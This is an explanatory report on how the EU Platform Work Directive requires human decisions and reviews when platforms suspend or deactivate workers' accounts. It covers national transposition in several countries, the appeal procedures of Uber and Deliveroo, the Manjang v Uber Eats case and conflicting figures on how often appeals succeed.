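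Article 11 is titled "Human review", but it doesn't specify who carries out the review. The paragraph on reviews mentions only "the digital labour platform". The directive requires appropriate competence and authority for the staff who oversee the system and for contact persons, but not for reviewers. Privacy International, a campaign group, summarises the directive as providing for human review by people with such competence and authority. Reviews should work that way, but the text doesn't require it.

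### The deadlines in one case

Suppose the courier with the failing phone works in a country whose law copies the directive. An employee sees that her account was flagged for being online on two phones at once and suspends it.

| Day | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Wednesday 13 January 2027 | The employee suspends the account, and the courier receives written reasons |
| 5 | Monday 18 January | The platform receives her request for a review |
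| 14 | Wednesday 27 January | Rectification is due, if the two weeks run from the suspension |
| 19 | Monday 1 February | The platform's reply is due |
| 33 | Monday 15 February | Latest date for rectification, if the two weeks run from the reply |

The deadline for rectification is less clear than the deadline for the reply. Article 11(3) requires the platform to rectify the decision "within two weeks of the adoption of the decision". If "the decision" means the original decision, the platform must reopen the account by day 14, five days before it has to tell the courier whether it agrees with her.

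Wray reads the sentence this way without discussing the odd result. Equinet (2024), the network of European equality bodies, repeats the directive's wording in its summary and leaves the question open. The recitals don't settle it either. Recital 49 mentions two weeks for the reply but only "without undue delay" for the rectification, so it gives no starting point for a second count.

The main argument for counting the time for rectification from the day of the reply is practical. A platform can't correct a mistake until it knows about it, and a worker who asks for a review on day 20 would otherwise be asking after that time had run out. But this reading fits the wording poorly. The sentence begins with "the decision referred to in paragraph 1", which is the suspension, and it would be strange if "decision" meant something else a few words later. Article 11 also calls the result of a review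 a "reply", not a decision.

The day-14 reading makes more sense if the duty to rectify doesn't depend on a request, and Article 11(3) doesn't mention one. On this reading, a platform that unlawfully suspends someone has two weeks from the suspension to correct it, whether or not she complains. The deadline for replying to a request is separate. If her request arrives on day 5, the platform should examine it within nine days. If it finds the mistake only on day 19, it is late, and it should reopen the account at once and compensate her for the delay. This seems the better reading, but until a court rules on it, a platform could reasonably argue for the other one.

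Article 11 does not require the platform to let her work during the review. Even on the reading that favours her, she could lose two weeks of income because of a broken phone. She also may not be entitled to compensation for those weeks once her account is reopened, because Article 11 offers it only where rectification "is not possible". She could argue that rectification is not possible because the shifts she missed cannot be restored.

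The platform only has to rectify a decision if it infringes the worker's rights, and not every wrong decision does. Recital 49 gives labour rights, the right to non-discrimination and data protection as examples. A worker who is an employee can often rely on dismissal law. If the platform concluded that a self-employed courier was sharing her account with someone else, she might have to argue that it used inaccurate data about her, contrary to the GDPR. If the data were accurate and the platform's staff member merely judged them too harshly, it is less clear which right the platform has infringed.

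### A decision "taken by a human being"

The directive doesn't define what counts as a human decision. Article 10(5) sets no minimum time for the decision, doesn't require the employee to look at anything besides the flag, and gives the worker no right to a hearing before the suspension.

Read literally, Article 10(5) would have allowed Uber's old process in Krakow for permanent deactivations, although the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found no proof that the employees' work was more than symbolic. On the same reading, a platform could claim to comply by showing an employee's name and a time for each suspension, even if that employee confirmed 200 suspensions in an hour.

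The text offers some support for the literal reading. The directive requires contact persons and the people who oversee the software to have competence, training and authority, but Article 10(5) requires only a human being. A platform could argue that the lawmakers deliberately left these conditions out of Article 10(5). It could add that the protection from dismissal covers staff with "the function of oversight and evaluation", which may not include an employee who handles fraud flags.

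But the directive is meant to add to the GDPR, and recital 48 presents the human decision as a requirement beyond those in Article 22. It would make little sense for the stricter law to accept token involvement that the GDPR guidelines reject. The reasoning in SCHUFA also supports this view. Courts should therefore read Article 10(5) as requiring a person who could have decided otherwise and who considered whether to do so.

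The EDPS (2025) defines meaningful human oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of a system's decisions, rather than a procedural formality. This definition could serve as a standard for human review under the directive, but it was written for automated decisions in general, so it doesn't bind anyone who interprets the directive. It is also demanding, because a platform would need evidence that its employees catch mistakes, for example from tests with planted errors or from suspensions that they refused.

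National lawmakers can fill the gap because Article 28 allows more specific data protection rules on human decisions and reviews, by law or by collective agreement. A country could require platforms to hear the worker before deciding. The Commission must review the directive by 2 December 2029, with particular attention to intermediaries and the presumption of employment rather than human decisions.

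### Instant blocks for fraud and safety

Article 10(5) contains no exception for emergencies. If a passenger reports an assault in the middle of the night, software may not suspend the driver by itself, even temporarily.

Platforms can still act quickly on reports of violence. The directive doesn't require a full investigation before a suspension, so an employee on night duty could read the report, suspend the driver within minutes and leave the investigation for later. All but the smallest platforms already have staff or contractors who answer urgent messages, but a very small one might struggle to have somebody available at all hours.

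Fraud checks are harder to review because there are so many of them. Foodinho's 2022 figures for Italy average about 148 blocks and 17 deactivations a day. If each block took five minutes to review and each deactivation half an hour, the work would take about 21 hours a day, roughly the working day of three people. This would add to staff costs, but it seems manageable for a company with more than 36,000 active riders. Some of the reviews would achieve little, and an employee who confirms expired licences all day may soon confirm doubtful fraud flags just as routinely.

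It can be unclear whether a failed identity check involves a decision at all. If a courier's selfie doesn't match her profile photo and the app refuses to let her start, the platform may argue that it has decided nothing, just as when someone mistypes a password. The directive permits checks that compare a face with the same person's earlier photo, and recital 59 calls reliable identity verification "key" because of rented accounts. So the lawmakers expected such checks, but they didn't specify what a platform may do when somebody fails one.

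Asking the worker for a second photo doesn't seem to be a suspension. Keeping her out until an office opens on Monday looks very much like one, particularly as the recitals count any limitation on her ability to work through the account. In cases between these, the length of the block probably matters most, and platforms could keep it short by having an employee compare the photos immediately. Uber's argument that its suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief may help it under Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies only to decisions with significant effects. It would help less under Article 10(5) of the Directive, which doesn't say how long a suspension has to last.

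### Who is a "business user"?

Article 11 does not apply to platform workers who are also "business users" under Regulation (EU) 2019/1150, which covers the fair treatment of businesses that sell through online intermediaries. A business user offers goods or services to consumers through such an intermediary. A self-employed cleaner who sets her own prices and finds private customers through an app could be one. Someone who labels images for companies probably isn't, because her clients aren't consumers.

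The rights in Article 11 extend to some independent contractors, although a summary in the National Law Review treats them all as excluded. Recital 54 extends the review of significant decisions to people without an employment relationship and lets the 2019 regulation prevail only for business users. Article 15 also allows representatives of self-employed workers to request reviews under Article 11, which would be pointless if no self-employed worker had that right.

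Whether couriers and drivers are business users remains uncertain. In 2017 the EU Court of Justice held, in a case about the UberPop service, that Uber provided a transport service and not merely an intermediation service. If the same is true of Uber's current services, its drivers may not be business users, in which case Article 11 would protect them. Platforms that call their workers independent businesses have a reason to argue that they are business users.

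The 2019 regulation gives business users some protection of their own. A platform that restricts or suspends a business user must give reasons by the time the decision takes effect. It must normally give 30 days' notice before ending its service to a user entirely, but it can skip the notice if the user has repeatedly breached its terms. Unless it is a small company, it must also run a free internal complaints system and handle complaints within a reasonable time.

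The notice period is better than anything in Article 11. But the regulation sets no fixed deadline for answering a business user suspended on 13 January, and it doesn't expressly require a person to handle her complaint. Because the exclusion covers only Article 11, Article 10(5) still entitles her to a human decision before she is suspended, but she has no right to the two-week review.

Couriers who work for a subcontractor must have the same protection as those who contract directly with the platform, which creates another difficulty. Wray gives the example of a worker who is employed by an intermediary and wants a human review. The platform runs the software and would have to carry out the review, but her contract is with the intermediary. The two companies would have to cooperate, and each might send her to the other.

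### Redress outside the platform

Under Article 11, the platform reviews its own decisions. The directive doesn't require an independent reviewer, or even a different employee from the one who suspended an account. If the platform refuses to change its decision, the courier has to look for help elsewhere.

Article 18 entitles a platform worker to timely, effective and impartial dispute resolution, and to compensation if the platform has infringed their rights under the directive. Wray explains that disputes may be resolved in court, by an administrative body or through an out-of-court settlement, depending on national law. Few people would go to court alone over two weeks of a courier's wages, so Article 19 lets workers' representatives and organisations with a legitimate interest bring proceedings on behalf of one or more workers. Wray points out that in many countries unions can represent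 workers only in labour courts, while disputes over data go to civil courts. The directive should allow unions to represent workers in both.

Article 21, on evidence, may be the most valuable of these rules for human review. It requires that courts and authorities be able to order a platform to disclose relevant evidence, and that courts be able to do so even if the evidence is confidential. A court could use such an order to obtain the records that the drivers in Amsterdam lacked, and see when an employee opened a file, how long it stayed open and how often the team had refused a suspension.

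A judge still has to decide to make such an order. The directive doesn't require platforms to prove that a person took the decision. In disputes over dismissals, it shifts the burden of proof only for retaliation. If a worker establishes facts suggesting that the platform removed her for using her rights under the directive, the platform must prove that it had another reason. This would help a courier who loses her account soon after she asks for a review. Ben Ali, who lost his account after organising protests, might not have been able to use this rule, since the directive doesn't clearly give workers a right to protest in the street.

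The regulators who enforce the GDPR will also enforce the data protection aspects of the rules on algorithmic management. They can impose fines up to the GDPR's ceiling of €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Labour inspectorates or similar bodies handle other breaches, for which each country sets its own penalties. Two authorities could therefore examine the same deactivation, one to check whether a person made the decision and the other to check whether the platform had a fair reason. Article 24 requires them to cooperate.

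### What platforms and unions want

Wray, an opponent of the platforms, describes their intense lobbying over the national laws, mostly about employment status. In Poland, for example, employers proposed that any one of four signs of independence should prevent a worker from using the presumption of employment. The platforms would no doubt describe their aims differently.

Uber's objections in Amsterdam about trade secrets and fraud are still relevant. Article 9 makes the fraud concern more pressing, because a platform must disclose the main parameters and their relative importance to everyone who asks, including people who registered to cheat. But the article doesn't appear to require platforms to publish the exact thresholds that trigger a flag.

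Under the directive, workers' representatives can call in a data expert only when the platform consults them about introducing or substantially changing its systems. The platform pays for the expert if it has more than 250 workers in the country. The ETUC guide proposes that national lawmakers go beyond this minimum by extending the expert's help to all the rights on algorithmic management, including requests for a review. This is sensible for reviews of fraud scores, which a courier can hardly challenge without technical help. The guide also calls for criminal sanctions against executives who hire workers on a falsely self-employed basis, but these would not improve the quality of reviews.

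The unions also want the same rights for people who don't work for platforms. A warehouse employee whose shifts depend on similar software has no right under the directive to a human decision or a two-week review. The European Parliament's *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), a resolution of 17 December 2025, makes recommendations to the Commission on algorithmic management at work in general. The Commission welcomed the resolution on 10 March 2026 but did not commit to legislation, according to Agence Europe (2026).

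## Has the directive become national law?

By the deadline of 2 December 2026, only four of the EU's 27 member states had turned the directive into national law: Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. The Hungarian news site 444 reported this count, citing EUobserver. In late November, Human Rights Watch had counted only Estonia, Italy and Slovakia. The Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026) reported on 27 October that no country had fully transposed the directive. Italy adopted its law six days later. For the other three countries, the counts may differ because the sources used different standards for how much of the directive a law must cover.

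About ten more countries had finished consultations or published work plans by the deadline. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had implemented parts of the directive. Eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft by late November.

Neither count includes the name of the Slovak or Lithuanian act or its rules on deactivation. Most of the political dispute over the directive has been about employment status, so being on the list is weak evidence of how a country treats human decisions.

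### Italy's decree

Italy's law is Legislative Decree no. 208 of 2 November 2026. It appeared in the Official Gazette on 14 November and took effect on 2 December. Lavori Pubblici's *D.Lgs. 208/2026* (2026) describes its main rules on human decisions and reviews, which mostly follow the directive but depart from it on some important points:

| Point | Directive | Italian decree |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting, suspending or closing an account | A human being takes the decision | Only a human being may take the decision; otherwise it is void |
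| Exception | None | Suspension for up to 72 hours to prevent fraud or unauthorised access, or for safety |
| Written reasons for such a decision | By the day it takes effect | The same |
| Explanation on request | Oral or written, without undue delay | Written, within 15 days |
| Answer to a request for review | Within two weeks | Within 14 days |

The directive doesn't specify what happens to an account that software closed by itself. In Italy such a closure is void, which benefits workers because a courier could ask a court to treat her account as open without first disproving the accusation against her. She would still need evidence that no person made the decision, and the platform holds the records.

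The 72-hour exception is a serious weakness. Open's *Rider, stop ai licenziamenti decisi dagli algoritmi* (2026) explains that software may suspend an account automatically during this time. If the courier with the failing phone lost access at nine on Saturday morning, the platform would probably describe two phones on one account as suspected fraud or unauthorised access. It could then keep her offline through the weekend, until nine on Tuesday, without anyone looking at the case.

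This part of the decree looks incompatible with the directive, because Article 10(5) contains no such exception. The exception was also missing from the draft that the government sent to parliament in July, the Camera dei Deputati's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante recepimento della direttiva (UE) 2024/2831* (2026). Before the exception appeared, Cybersecurity360's *Lavoro su piattaforme digitali* judged the planned decree substantially faithful to the directive.

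A fixed 72-hour limit has some merit, since Foodinho gave riders six days to respond while their accounts stayed suspended. But its value depends largely on whether a platform may start a new 72-hour period whenever its software raises another flag.

Because of the exception, platforms in Italy may now also claim that the decree is one of the national laws that can permit solely automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. The Garante would then have to judge whether a review that can take 14 days is a suitable safeguard against a three-day suspension.

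### Who reviews the decision in Italy

The July draft was more specific than the directive about who carries out a review. It required platforms to name a contact person with the necessary competence, training and authority to discuss the decision and, where appropriate, deal with its review. Key4biz's *Rider, in arrivo le tutele* (2026) reports that the final decree also requires that competent and independent staff be able to change or reject a decision. This comes close to legally requiring substantive review, but it does not guarantee enough time or good evidence.

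The deadlines are poorly coordinated. A courier who requests an explanation and a review on the same day may get the review's outcome on day 14 and the explanation on day 15. If the platform has closed her account, it must already have given her written reasons. The problem is greater for workers who want to contest a less drastic decision, such as a change in the jobs they get, and don't yet know the reasons for it.

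The draft was clearer than the directive on correcting mistakes. It gave platforms 14 days from the adoption of the contested decision, so if the courier's suspension on 13 January infringed her rights, the platform would have had to restore her account by 27 January. Even after the correction, she could still have claimed for any further loss, which could have covered the missed shifts. Open's account of the final decree mentions compensation only where the platform can't correct the decision.

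But the draft's duty to correct applied to a decision "taken by the automated system". A strict reading would exclude a suspension that an employee approved after the system flagged possible fraud. Such cases should become normal under the new rules. A court could avoid this exclusion by reading the clause in light of the directive, which also covers decisions that software only supports.

Scholars disagreed more about who could use these clauses than about the clauses themselves. Benincasa (2026), in *Lavoro mediante piattaforma digitale*, found that the draft's general provision covered self-employed workers more broadly than the directive did. Dagnino, in *La nozione di piattaforma di lavoro digitale nello schema di decreto legislativo*, warned that the draft's definition of a platform might be too narrow because it reworked the directive's list of exclusions. A company outside the definition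 would have no duty under the decree to let a person decide.

### Penalties in Italy

The national labour inspectorate enforces the human-decision rule, as the labour minister announced in Teleborsa's *CdM, avviato esame su decreto per lavoro sulle piattaforme digitali* (2026). Breaking the rule carries a fine of €3,000 to €10,000. The July draft doubled the fine if the breach led to a suspension or the end of the contract, affected more than fifty workers, or met certain other conditions. Nearly every unlawful deactivation would meet one of these conditions, so the realistic range for one under the draft was €6,000 to €20,000.

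Sky TG24's *Direttiva Rider, dalla subordinazione all'algoritmo* (2026) reports fines of up to €60,000 in serious cases. In the draft, the maximum fine doubled to that amount if a platform found a high risk of discrimination or a violation of workers' rights and failed to correct the system. The €60,000 maximum didn't apply to failing to have a human make a decision.

The size of a fine also depends on what the inspectorate counts as one breach. The draft set some fines per worker and others per system, but it did not specify either basis for unlawful deactivations. If software closed 1,000 accounts, the platform might owe at least €6 million if each closure counted as a breach, or at most €20,000 if they all counted as one. The lower sum would be less than the yearly cost of one reviewer.

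The Garante can still impose larger fines than the inspectorate under the GDPR, such as its €5 million fine against Foodinho, but only if it finds a breach of data protection law. A platform might therefore face only the inspectorate's fine for a short automatic suspension that broke the decree but didn't affect the worker significantly enough for Article 22 to apply.

### Estonia and Poland

Estonia chose to do the minimum. A ministry adviser said in July that a person would have to take part when a platform dismisses a worker, blocks an account or limits payments (Деловые ведомости, *Платформы довольны*, 2026). If nobody took part, the worker could demand a review. This is a weaker remedy than Italy's, which voids the decision.

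"Take part" is also weaker than "taken by a human being", because an employee who clicks "confirm" has arguably taken part. But "take part" comes from an official's paraphrase of the bill, and Wolt praised the bill for following the directive's text without adding anything. Bolt, the Estonian ride-hailing and delivery company, was also satisfied, mainly because its drivers could remain independent. The bill required platforms to tell the labour inspectorate how many workers they had and what contracts and hours those workers had, which would not show how often reviewers reopen accounts.

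Erkki Keldo, the minister responsible, promised more in ERR News' *How will the incoming platform work law affect workers' security?* (2026), saying that platforms would have "the burden of proof" when they block an account. Such a rule would go beyond the directive, and it would have helped the drivers in Amsterdam in 2021. But Keldo also promised to transpose only the minimum the directive requires, so he may have meant only that platforms must give reasons. Kaire Holts, a researcher at Tallinn University of Technology, told ERR that platforms had lobbied hard while workers' representatives seemed to be absent from the debate.

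Poland's labour ministry published a draft on 6 August 2026 that is more ambitious about employment status than about human decisions. According to The Legal 500, it requires human involvement when a platform ends a contract or restricts, suspends or deletes an account. Unlike the directive, it does not mention restricting or suspending the contract itself. The gap is probably small, because a platform can hardly suspend a courier's contract without blocking her account, and the draft also covers any decision that causes equivalent harm.

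Poland would fine platforms up to 60,000 zlotys (about €13,800) for failing to report or provide information. Fines for data protection breaches involving automated systems could reach €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If failing to have a human make a required decision counts as such a breach, a Polish platform could face a far larger fine than Italy's labour inspectorate can impose.

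Another provision in the draft could help protect deactivated workers. If a platform ends a worker's contract while the labour inspectorate is examining whether she is an employee, and she is found to be one, her employment contract is treated as starting from the beginning of the inspection or the notice of proceedings. A platform would therefore gain less by removing her before the decision.

### Why Germany and France are late

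France's labour minister has acknowledged that the country will miss the deadline, and Germany has not published a draft. Neither delay has a single established cause, but Human Rights Watch suspects that some governments hope the EU will weaken the directive, as it did its corporate sustainability rules in 2026. Employers' groups are already pressing the Commission for changes.

Germany also has a practical problem with workers' representation. Works councils, which employees elect at individual workplaces, normally have a say when an employer introduces technology to monitor staff. *EU Platform Work Directive*, Parekh and Bell's survey for the law firm Littler, reports that the Federal Labour Court ruled in January 2026 that a delivery area managed only through an app isn't an "establishment" that can have its own works council. German lawmakers therefore need another way for couriers to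 be consulted about the software that flags them.

This doesn't explain why there is no draft on human decisions, which don't depend on works councils. In *A window of opportunity at risk*, Witzak (2026) complained that the German debate had narrowed to employment status. Witzak called for enforceable rights to human review and safeguards against opaque deactivation.

In France, the dispute over employment status is also likely to be expensive for platforms. Parekh and Bell quote a French colleague who expects more lawsuits once platforms have to disprove employment, instead of workers having to prove it. A rule requiring human decisions would be cheaper and less controversial, but it has to wait for the status rules if the government transposes the whole directive in one law.

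### What the Commission can do

On the day of the deadline, the Commission urged governments to transpose the directive "swiftly, fully and effectively", The Brussels Times reported. It can now open infringement proceedings by sending a government a formal letter. If the answer doesn't satisfy it, the Commission sends a final warning, called a reasoned opinion, and can then take the country to the EU Court of Justice.

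The Commission often sends the first letters within two months, but the rest of the process is slow. In 2025 the Court fined Germany €34 million for transposing the whistle-blower directive late, and Spain €6.8 million, plus €19,700 a day, over the directive on work-life balance. The deadlines had passed in December 2021 and August 2022, so the judgments took about three years. At that pace, the first fines over the Platform Work Directive would come around the end of 2029, when the Commission is also due to review it.

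Spain's daily penalty comes to about €7 million a year, a small sum for a national government, and none of the money goes to workers. Most countries transpose a directive before a case leads to fines, and the threat of fines probably does more to make them comply than the fines themselves.

Proceedings over Italy's 72-hour exception would be harder. When a country has adopted a law but got part of it wrong, the Court normally has to find the breach first and can impose a fine only in a second case, if the country still doesn't comply.

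### What binds platforms in the meantime

A courier in Berlin or Paris can't simply rely on Article 10(5) against a platform. Mondaq's *Did Member States Meet The Deadline?* (2026), which discusses the EU's directive on equal pay, sets out the general rule that workers can't bring claims against private employers under a directive their country hasn't transposed. National courts may still interpret existing law in light of the directive. A judge deciding whether a platform ended a contract in good faith might, for example, ask whether a person had looked at the case. But the judge can't read a duty into a statute that plainly excludes it.

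A worker can also sue the state for losses caused by its failure to transpose a directive, though hardly anyone would do so over two weeks of a courier's wages. The failure must be serious enough, and the directive must have been meant to give her the right in question.

The GDPR therefore remains the main protection in most of the EU, even though Article 22 has exceptions and the regulation sets no two-week deadline for reviews.

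Since 2021 Spain has presumed that delivery couriers are employees, so dismissal law applies when a platform cuts them off. Spanish employers must also disclose information about algorithms that affect employment decisions, a duty that Parekh and Bell point out extends well beyond platforms. Neither rule requires a person to make these decisions. The presumption doesn't cover ride-hailing drivers, so a driver in Madrid would gain more than a courier if Spain transposed the directive.

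The EU AI Act will eventually regulate many of these systems. It classes AI that helps to manage workers or decide on their contracts as high-risk. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand and override their output, and companies that use them must assign oversight to people with competence, training and authority. These rules require people to oversee the system, but not to decide on every deactivation.

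These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Commission proposed changes to the Act in November 2025, and the EU adopted them as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, according to Tufarelli and La Porta (2026). The duties for employment systems now start on 2 December 2027, a year after the platform directive's deadline. The separate proposal to rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR is still under negotiation.

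Under Italy's July draft, a platform with high-risk AI would have met the decree's requirements for competent oversight staff by taking the AI Act's oversight measures, which, because of the delay, no platform has to take before December 2027. The final decree keeps the AI Act's duties alongside its own and also covers software that isn't AI. This wider coverage matters for the courier with two phones, because a simple rule that flags any account with two devices online may fall outside the AI Act.

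## What happens when a worker contests a deactivation?

In most of the EU, where governments have yet to write the directive into national law, a deactivated worker's first remedy is usually the platform's own appeal procedure. After the AP fined Uber in August 2026, a spokesperson quoted by Vimal defended the company by citing its "human reviews, robust safeguards, and the opportunity for drivers to appeal". Uber and Deliveroo describe publicly how workers can appeal, but outsiders can rarely check the companies' claims against a real case.

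### What Uber and Deliveroo promise

In *Understanding why drivers can lose access to their accounts*, Uber promises drivers in Italy that "there will always be a manual human review". It promises the same to drivers and couriers in Ireland. A driver can appeal a permanent deactivation through the Review Center, a part of the app available only to people who have lost their accounts. Uber also describes appeals for people who have lost access to one kind of work, such as alcohol deliveries.

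Deliveroo claims to give riders both a human decision and a human review. On a help page online in February 2025, it told UK riders that a person reviews each case before the company ends a contract, and that a team member reviews it again if the rider objects. Deliveroo's *Help section* for Italy had the same wording in September 2025.

| Point | Uber (Ireland and Italy) | Deliveroo (UK) |
|---|---|---|
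| Where to appeal | Review Center in the app, sometimes customer support | Rider Support; the GMB union can appeal for its members |
| What the worker can appeal | Loss of access for more than seven days, except in "the most serious cases" | The end of the contract |
| Who reads the appeal | A person, not further described | "A member of the team" |
| What the worker can add | Any further information, including recordings where permitted | Not specified |
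| Time limit | None given | "As soon as possible" |
| Conversation with the reviewer | Not promised | Not promised |

Uber doesn't specify whether its manual review happens before or after the driver loses access. The seven-day threshold means a driver suspended from Friday to Wednesday isn't promised an appeal. A driver accused of assault may not be promised one either, although a mistake would harm that driver the most. Article 11 of the directive contains neither limit, so Uber will have to offer more to the workers the directive covers.

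Both companies say they explain their reasons, though Uber makes an exception when doing so would put other users at risk. Neither promises to show the worker the evidence, such as login records or a rejected selfie. Uber includes the driver's perspective "whenever possible" before it deactivates an account. Glovo's Italian company went further, at least formally, by giving riders six days to respond before it permanently closed their accounts.

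Uber can be more precise about appeals when a law requires it. Under its *Maryland Driver Deactivation Policy*, which applies from 1 January 2027, the company will generally decide an appeal within 15 days, and either side can ask for one 15-day extension. Uber may uphold a deactivation only if the evidence makes a violation more likely than not. But the policy doesn't treat "failure to comply with facial recognition checks" as a deactivation, so a driver the software fails to recognise may have no right to appeal. In Colorado, Uber promises that manual reviews will always play a role, but doesn't promise one in every case.

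Riders can also lose income before there is a final decision to appeal. According to Deliveroo's *Why can't I access my rider account?*, the company may put an account on hold while it investigates suspicious activity, such as manipulated location data. Meanwhile, the rider can't make deliveries or use the app's cash-out feature. Deliveroo says the hold is "for your protection", which makes sense if someone has hijacked the account but not if the rider is the suspect. In Belgium, however, Deliveroo's *Community Guidelines* promised in January 2025 that a person would lead an investigation before the company took any action on an account.

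In these descriptions, neither company offers to pay reinstated workers for the time they were offline. Deliveroo says only that it will be happy to reverse a mistaken decision so that the rider can work again.

### How Uber Eats removed Pa Edrissa Manjang

Pa Edrissa Manjang, who works in Oxfordshire, began delivering for Uber Eats in November 2019. His legal case left an unusually detailed record of what happens inside a platform when a courier asks for human review. Most of that record comes from two preliminary rulings, the Employment Tribunals' *Mr P E Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd Others* (2022) and *Mr P A Edrissa Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd Others* (2023). The rulings mainly record what each side claimed, because the case never reached a trial.

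According to Uber, couriers could choose whether software or people compared their identity-check selfies with their profile photos. If a courier chose people, three specialists reviewed the selfie, which failed if at least two saw a mismatch. If the software detected a mismatch, three people checked its result. A second recorded failure led to deactivation, and the courier could then ask a specialised Incident Response Team for a review.

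According to Uber, Manjang completed 43 of these checks between September 2020 and late April 2021. He passed all 36 done by software and six of the seven done by people. In the other one, human reviewers rejected his selfie of 1 December 2020. Uber then asked him to register a substitute, another person who delivers on a courier's behalf. He didn't, and Uber recorded a failure.

Manjang, who is Black, at first blamed racially biased facial recognition software, as did much of the press. If Uber's records are complete, people failed to recognise him. His lawyers disputed that the records were complete and argued that human checks can also disadvantage people from ethnic minorities. A human reviewer doesn't remove the risk of discrimination if they make the same kind of mistake as the software.

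Manjang lost his account under an internal Uber rule called "McFly", which the company disclosed during the litigation. The rule deactivated any courier who had failed an identity check, as Manjang had with his selfie, and then had four suspicious logins. Software flagged a login as suspicious if a change of device, combined with the time and place, suggested that several people were using the account. It counted four such logins on 28 and 29 April 2021.

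Uber argued that McFly was not fully automated, because a person had checked the photo or the courier could at least have asked for a check. This argument is weak, because the human check of Manjang's selfie happened almost five months earlier and concerned a different question. Nothing in the rulings indicates that anyone examined the four logins, or asked him about them, before Uber closed the account.

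### The night he asked for a human

Manjang described the following exchange in his claim:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 April 2021, 21:13 | Uber emails him that it has permanently suspended him for sharing his account |
| 23:56 | Uber tells him that he has failed a facial recognition check; he replies that he has shared nothing and that the algorithm seems racist |
| 1 May, after midnight | Uber repeats its decision, and he asks for a human being |
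| 01:01 | Uber tells him that it has sent his request to the relevant team |
| 08:58 | Uber repeats its decision because of "continued mismatches", and he asks for a person to review his photos |
| 10:58 | An agent called Ken assures him that Uber would never discriminate, but refuses a phone call and upholds the decision |

Uber sent Manjang its final rejection of his appeal less than 14 hours after the first email. Gizmodo reported that he later told the campaign groups behind *Managed by Bots*, a report on platform work, "You feel like you're working for a computer." But David Tan, Uber Eats' head of courier operations in the UK and Ireland, said that only the first email was automatic and that people were involved in sending all the later messages.

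These people could not have carried out a substantive review. Uber admitted that its support staff had no access to the records of the photo checks, so Ken could not have used them to compare the selfies with the profile photo. The first support team passed the complaint to a second, and neither passed it to the Incident Response Team. Uber called this a human error. Ken had told Manjang that Uber had reviewed his account, but the company was later "unable to establish what review (if any) took place", in words Manjang's lawyers quoted to the tribunal.

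Manjang had asked for a human to review his case. Several people dealt with it, but it never reached the team responsible for appeals. A phone call might have helped, because he could have explained where he was on 28 and 29 April and which phones he had used. Uber told the tribunal that it generally communicates with couriers by email and that only a few of its teams call them about their accounts.

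### Why he got his account back

Uber reopened Manjang's account on 16 September 2021, after 139 days. Uber said a reviewer had tried to look at the rejected selfie from December, but the photo was no longer available for privacy reasons. Because Uber could not confirm the earlier failure, it restored his access. Staff later recovered the photo and concluded that it was dark but probably showed Manjang.

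This review influenced the outcome and required only one old photo. If someone had examined the same selfie on 1 May, Manjang might have been back at work within a day.

It is unclear whether the appeal procedure or the threat of a lawsuit led to the review. Manjang began conciliation, the step before a tribunal claim, on 28 July. It ended on 8 September, and Uber reopened his account on 16 September. ADCU, his union, quotes James Farrar, the director of Worker Info Exchange, as saying that Uber reinstated Manjang after he filed the case, but the rulings date the claim to 28 September or 1 October. Uber refused to disclose how it had reached the decision, citing legal privilege, which suggests that lawyers were involved.

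Uber never messaged Manjang to say his account was open again. It blamed staff absences and confusion about which team should have told him, though it also said he had gone online about half an hour after the reactivation. His lawyers told the tribunal about another deactivation on 17 May 2022, two days before its first hearing. He must have regained access again, because he was still working for Uber Eats when the case ended.

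Manjang sued for indirect race discrimination, harassment and victimisation (treating someone badly for complaining about discrimination). Uber's lawyers pointed out that an employment tribunal can't decide whether a company has broken the GDPR, so Manjang had to contest the missing human review as part of a discrimination case. Uber asked the tribunal to dismiss the claim without a trial, arguing that he had never failed a computer check. The judge refused in July 2022 and largely confirmed her decision after another hearing in September 2023, because the process that led to the deactivation was still unclear.

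The parties settled in March 2024, before a 17-day final hearing scheduled for that November. The settlement meant that no tribunal would test whether the software was biased, as the law firm BCLP (2024) notes, or decide whether Uber's human review was adequate. BBC News' *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case* refers to "racially discriminatory" checks, but that description was Manjang's allegation. Uber told the BBC that its identity check "includes robust human review".

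Manjang received a financial settlement after his union and the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), Britain's equality watchdog, funded his legal claim. The EHRC's chair said in *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog* that Uber had given Manjang no clear and effective way to challenge the technology. The case was still at a preliminary stage two and a half years after he filed it, according to his lawyers at Bates Wells. Few couriers could pursue a claim for that long without similar funding. Tribunals do sometimes rule on deactivations. In April 2026, an Australian tribunal ordered Uber Eats to reactivate a driver, according to HRD's *Uber Eats ordered to reinstate driver as automated dismissal fails Fair Work* (2026).

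### How often appeals succeed

Manjang's experience may be unusual, and the available figures on other appeals conflict sharply. The clearest example comes from New York, where the Asian American Legal Defense and Education Fund (AALDEF) surveyed drivers about deactivation. The survey included 154 Uber drivers who had appealed, either directly to Uber or through the Independent Drivers Guild, which helps drivers with appeals. About 95 per cent of them said their appeals had failed, according to Documented's *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft's 'Unfair' Driver Deactivation Practices*.

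The guild, by contrast, says that its procedure got more than 4,000 New York drivers reinstated in a single year, or 90 per cent of all cases opened, and that every driver whose case went to arbitration returned to work. At that rate, about 139 of the 154 drivers would have got their accounts back, but according to the survey only about eight did. The guild's president suggested that fraudulent answers had distorted the survey, which had 341 responses.

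Both figures have weaknesses. Drivers who are still locked out have more reason to answer a survey about deactivation than drivers who returned to work after a few days. The guild is reporting the success of its own service, and it may open cases only for drivers with a good chance of winning. Its count could also include simple cases, such as missing documents.

Both figures could be roughly right if most of the surveyed drivers had appealed to Uber by themselves. In that case, Uber's own review would rarely help a driver without a representative. Documented doesn't separate appeals made alone from those made with a representative, so this remains a guess. If, as the guild reports, 90 per cent of about 4,400 contested cases ended in reinstatement, the platforms' original decisions in those cases were often wrong, or at least too weak to defend.

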